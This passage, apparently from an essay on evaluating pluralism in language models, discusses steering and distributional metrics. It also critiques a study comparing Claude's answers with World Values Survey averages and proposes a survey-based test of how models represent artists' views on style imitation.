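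The evaluator must also decide what counts as the model's share, which could be the probability the model assigns to each option, the split among its repeated answers, or the percentage it states when asked. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these as interchangeable. For an answer that describes a group, the stated percentage matters most because it is what the user reads.

### Whether a group label moves answers the right way

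In a steering test, the evaluator adds a group label to the prompt and checks whether the answers move towards that group's measured views. Wu and Bodhwani suggest calculating

improvement = distance from the default answers to the group's − distance from the labelled answers to the group's

Suppose 60 percent of illustrators object to style copying. Without a label, 30 percent of a model's answers contain an objection, so the distance is 0.30. When the prompt says "answer as an illustrator", 95 percent do, and the distance becomes 0.35. The improvement is −0.05 because the answers moved in the right direction but overshot 60 percent. If 70 percent of the answers with the label had contained an objection, the distance would have been 0.10 and the improvement 0.20. An evaluator who measured only how much the label changed the answers would have rated the first result higher, since the label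 moved them by 65 points instead of 40.

Control questions on which groups agree can reveal differences that a model has invented. Suppose 90 percent of illustrators and 88 percent of software engineers think it is wrong to sell an imitation under the original artist's name. A model that estimates 99 and 60 percent has turned a 2-point gap into a 39-point one. Chen and colleagues' tests on the World Values Survey suggest that such errors are common. The evaluator should also reword the group label, in case the model is reacting to one phrase, and check that the label doesn't affect unrelated tasks.

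### Claude and 90 national averages

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers with World Values Survey data from 90 countries, using 55 questions on which countries differ widely. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with Germany's averages (0.86). The United States came 14th (0.77), and Libya was last (0.28). On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's answer was outside the range of national averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 on a scale where 10 means always justifiable, while the highest national average was 9.02.

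Pourdavood describes these as positions "that no human population holds". That is true of the averages, but many people could still hold them. A country can average 9.02 only if some of its people answer 10, which is also outside the range. An average of 5.5 could mean that half the people answer 1 and half answer 10, or that everyone answers 5 or 6. Claude's 10 would match half the people in the first case and nobody in the second. Pourdavood also compared full answer distributions, which put the countries in nearly the same order, but a ranking of countries doesn't show which people within each one agree with Claude.

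Claude gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions, even at a high temperature. The prompt asked Claude for the option that best represented its own view, and a single respondent with settled opinions would also repeat the same answers. This repetition would be a serious fault if the prompt had asked Claude to simulate five citizens.

In another part of the study, users asked for advice on personal and political dilemmas and began with "I'm writing to you from" and the name of a country. A second copy of Claude rated the values that the advice implied. Naming the country changed the rating in 138 of 545 comparisons across 11 countries, moving it towards the national average in 83 and away from it in 55. The label therefore had little effect, and the ratings that changed moved towards the national average only somewhat more often than expected by chance.

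That may be better than it sounds, because a father in Egypt who asks what to do about his gay son may not share the average Egyptian's opinion. Moving the advice towards that average would attribute the national majority's view to him. A fairer test would be to ask Claude how Egyptians divide on the question and compare its answer with the survey. Earlier work that Pourdavood cites came closer to such a test by telling several GPT models to answer as a person from a given country. That instruction had more effect, bringing the models nearer to the survey data for 71 to 81 percent of countries.

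### What researchers have and haven't tested

Wu and Bodhwani mapped which kinds of pluralism researchers had tested and against whose views. They found 70 relevant works published by October 14, 2026. Of these, 29 named both a goal and a real population to compare the model with. Some tested more than one combination, so the table adds up to 38.

| Goal | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
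|---|---|---|---|
| Range of views (Overton) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Following a specified view (steerable) | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Matching how common views are (distributional) | 3 | 10 | 5 |

No eligible work tested whether a model covers the range of views *within* a subgroup or a country, which is the test most relevant to false consensus about artists. OvertonBench could show that a model represents both Americans who think piracy is theft and Americans who don't, but not that it represents the disagreement among artists.

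The zeros depend partly on the review's rules. One person coded the works, and Wu and Bodhwani say an empty cell means only that they found nothing that met their criteria. The zero for population-level steering is the least informative, because many steering methods follow a value or a perspective without naming a population.

### A test for artists

Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording which views each group's members consider relevant or defensible. A company deciding whether its model may imitate living artists could build on this idea.

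The sample might contain 400 illustrators, 400 painters and 400 photographers with a recognisable style, paid or unpaid, plus 400 people who aren't artists. The evaluator would draw the artists at random from several sources, such as association membership lists, portfolio websites and exhibition records, and would follow up with a random selection of those who don't reply.

She would then ask about 12 concrete cases, chosen after a pilot survey. Eight would divide artists, such as making a birthday card in a living illustrator's style or training on a painter's catalogue for a fee. Two would be control questions on which artists and other people agree. The last two would be cases on which nearly all artists agree, included to catch a model that invents disagreement.

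The list of reference views would come from artists' answers in their own words. People, rather than a model, would sort the answers into distinct positions, and all 1,200 artists would then mark the ones they hold and the ones they find defensible. A view would count towards coverage for illustrators if at least 5 percent of them (20 out of 400) held it. The margin of error at that level would be about 2 points. A rarer view would still count as valid if it appeared in the model's answer. A stereotype would earn no credit unless members of the group supported it.

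The model would describe each profession's views on each case many times, in response to several wordings of the question, first without the survey results and then with them in its prompt. The survey is unpublished, so a good answer without the results gives the main views and describes the split as unknown. In a separate steering test, the model would play 100 members of each profession.

| Test | Pass mark for each profession |
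|---|---|
| Coverage | Answers include at least 90 percent of the reference views on average |
| Validity | At least one member holds 95 percent or more of the distinct views in the answers |
| Shares, from memory | The model states no percentage without a source |
| Shares, with the survey results | The distance is at most 0.05, and no reference view is missing |
| Steering | The played members' answers are closer to the profession's than the default answers are |
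| Control questions | The model's gap between artists and others is within 5 points of the real gap |

These pass marks are judgment calls, so the evaluator should publish them before she sees any results. She should also report each profession separately.

To allow for uncertainty, she could recalculate each result on many random resamples of the respondents and of the model's answers. If the improvement from a label is 0.06 but ranges from −0.01 to 0.13 across the resamples, the test is inconclusive, and the model hasn't passed.

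A model can correctly report how many people hold each view and still misstate their reasons. For example, it might be right that 15 percent of illustrators welcome copying, but wrongly claim that this is because they don't value their own work. The evaluator could show each explanation to the illustrators who hold the view it describes and ask whether it states their reasons fairly.
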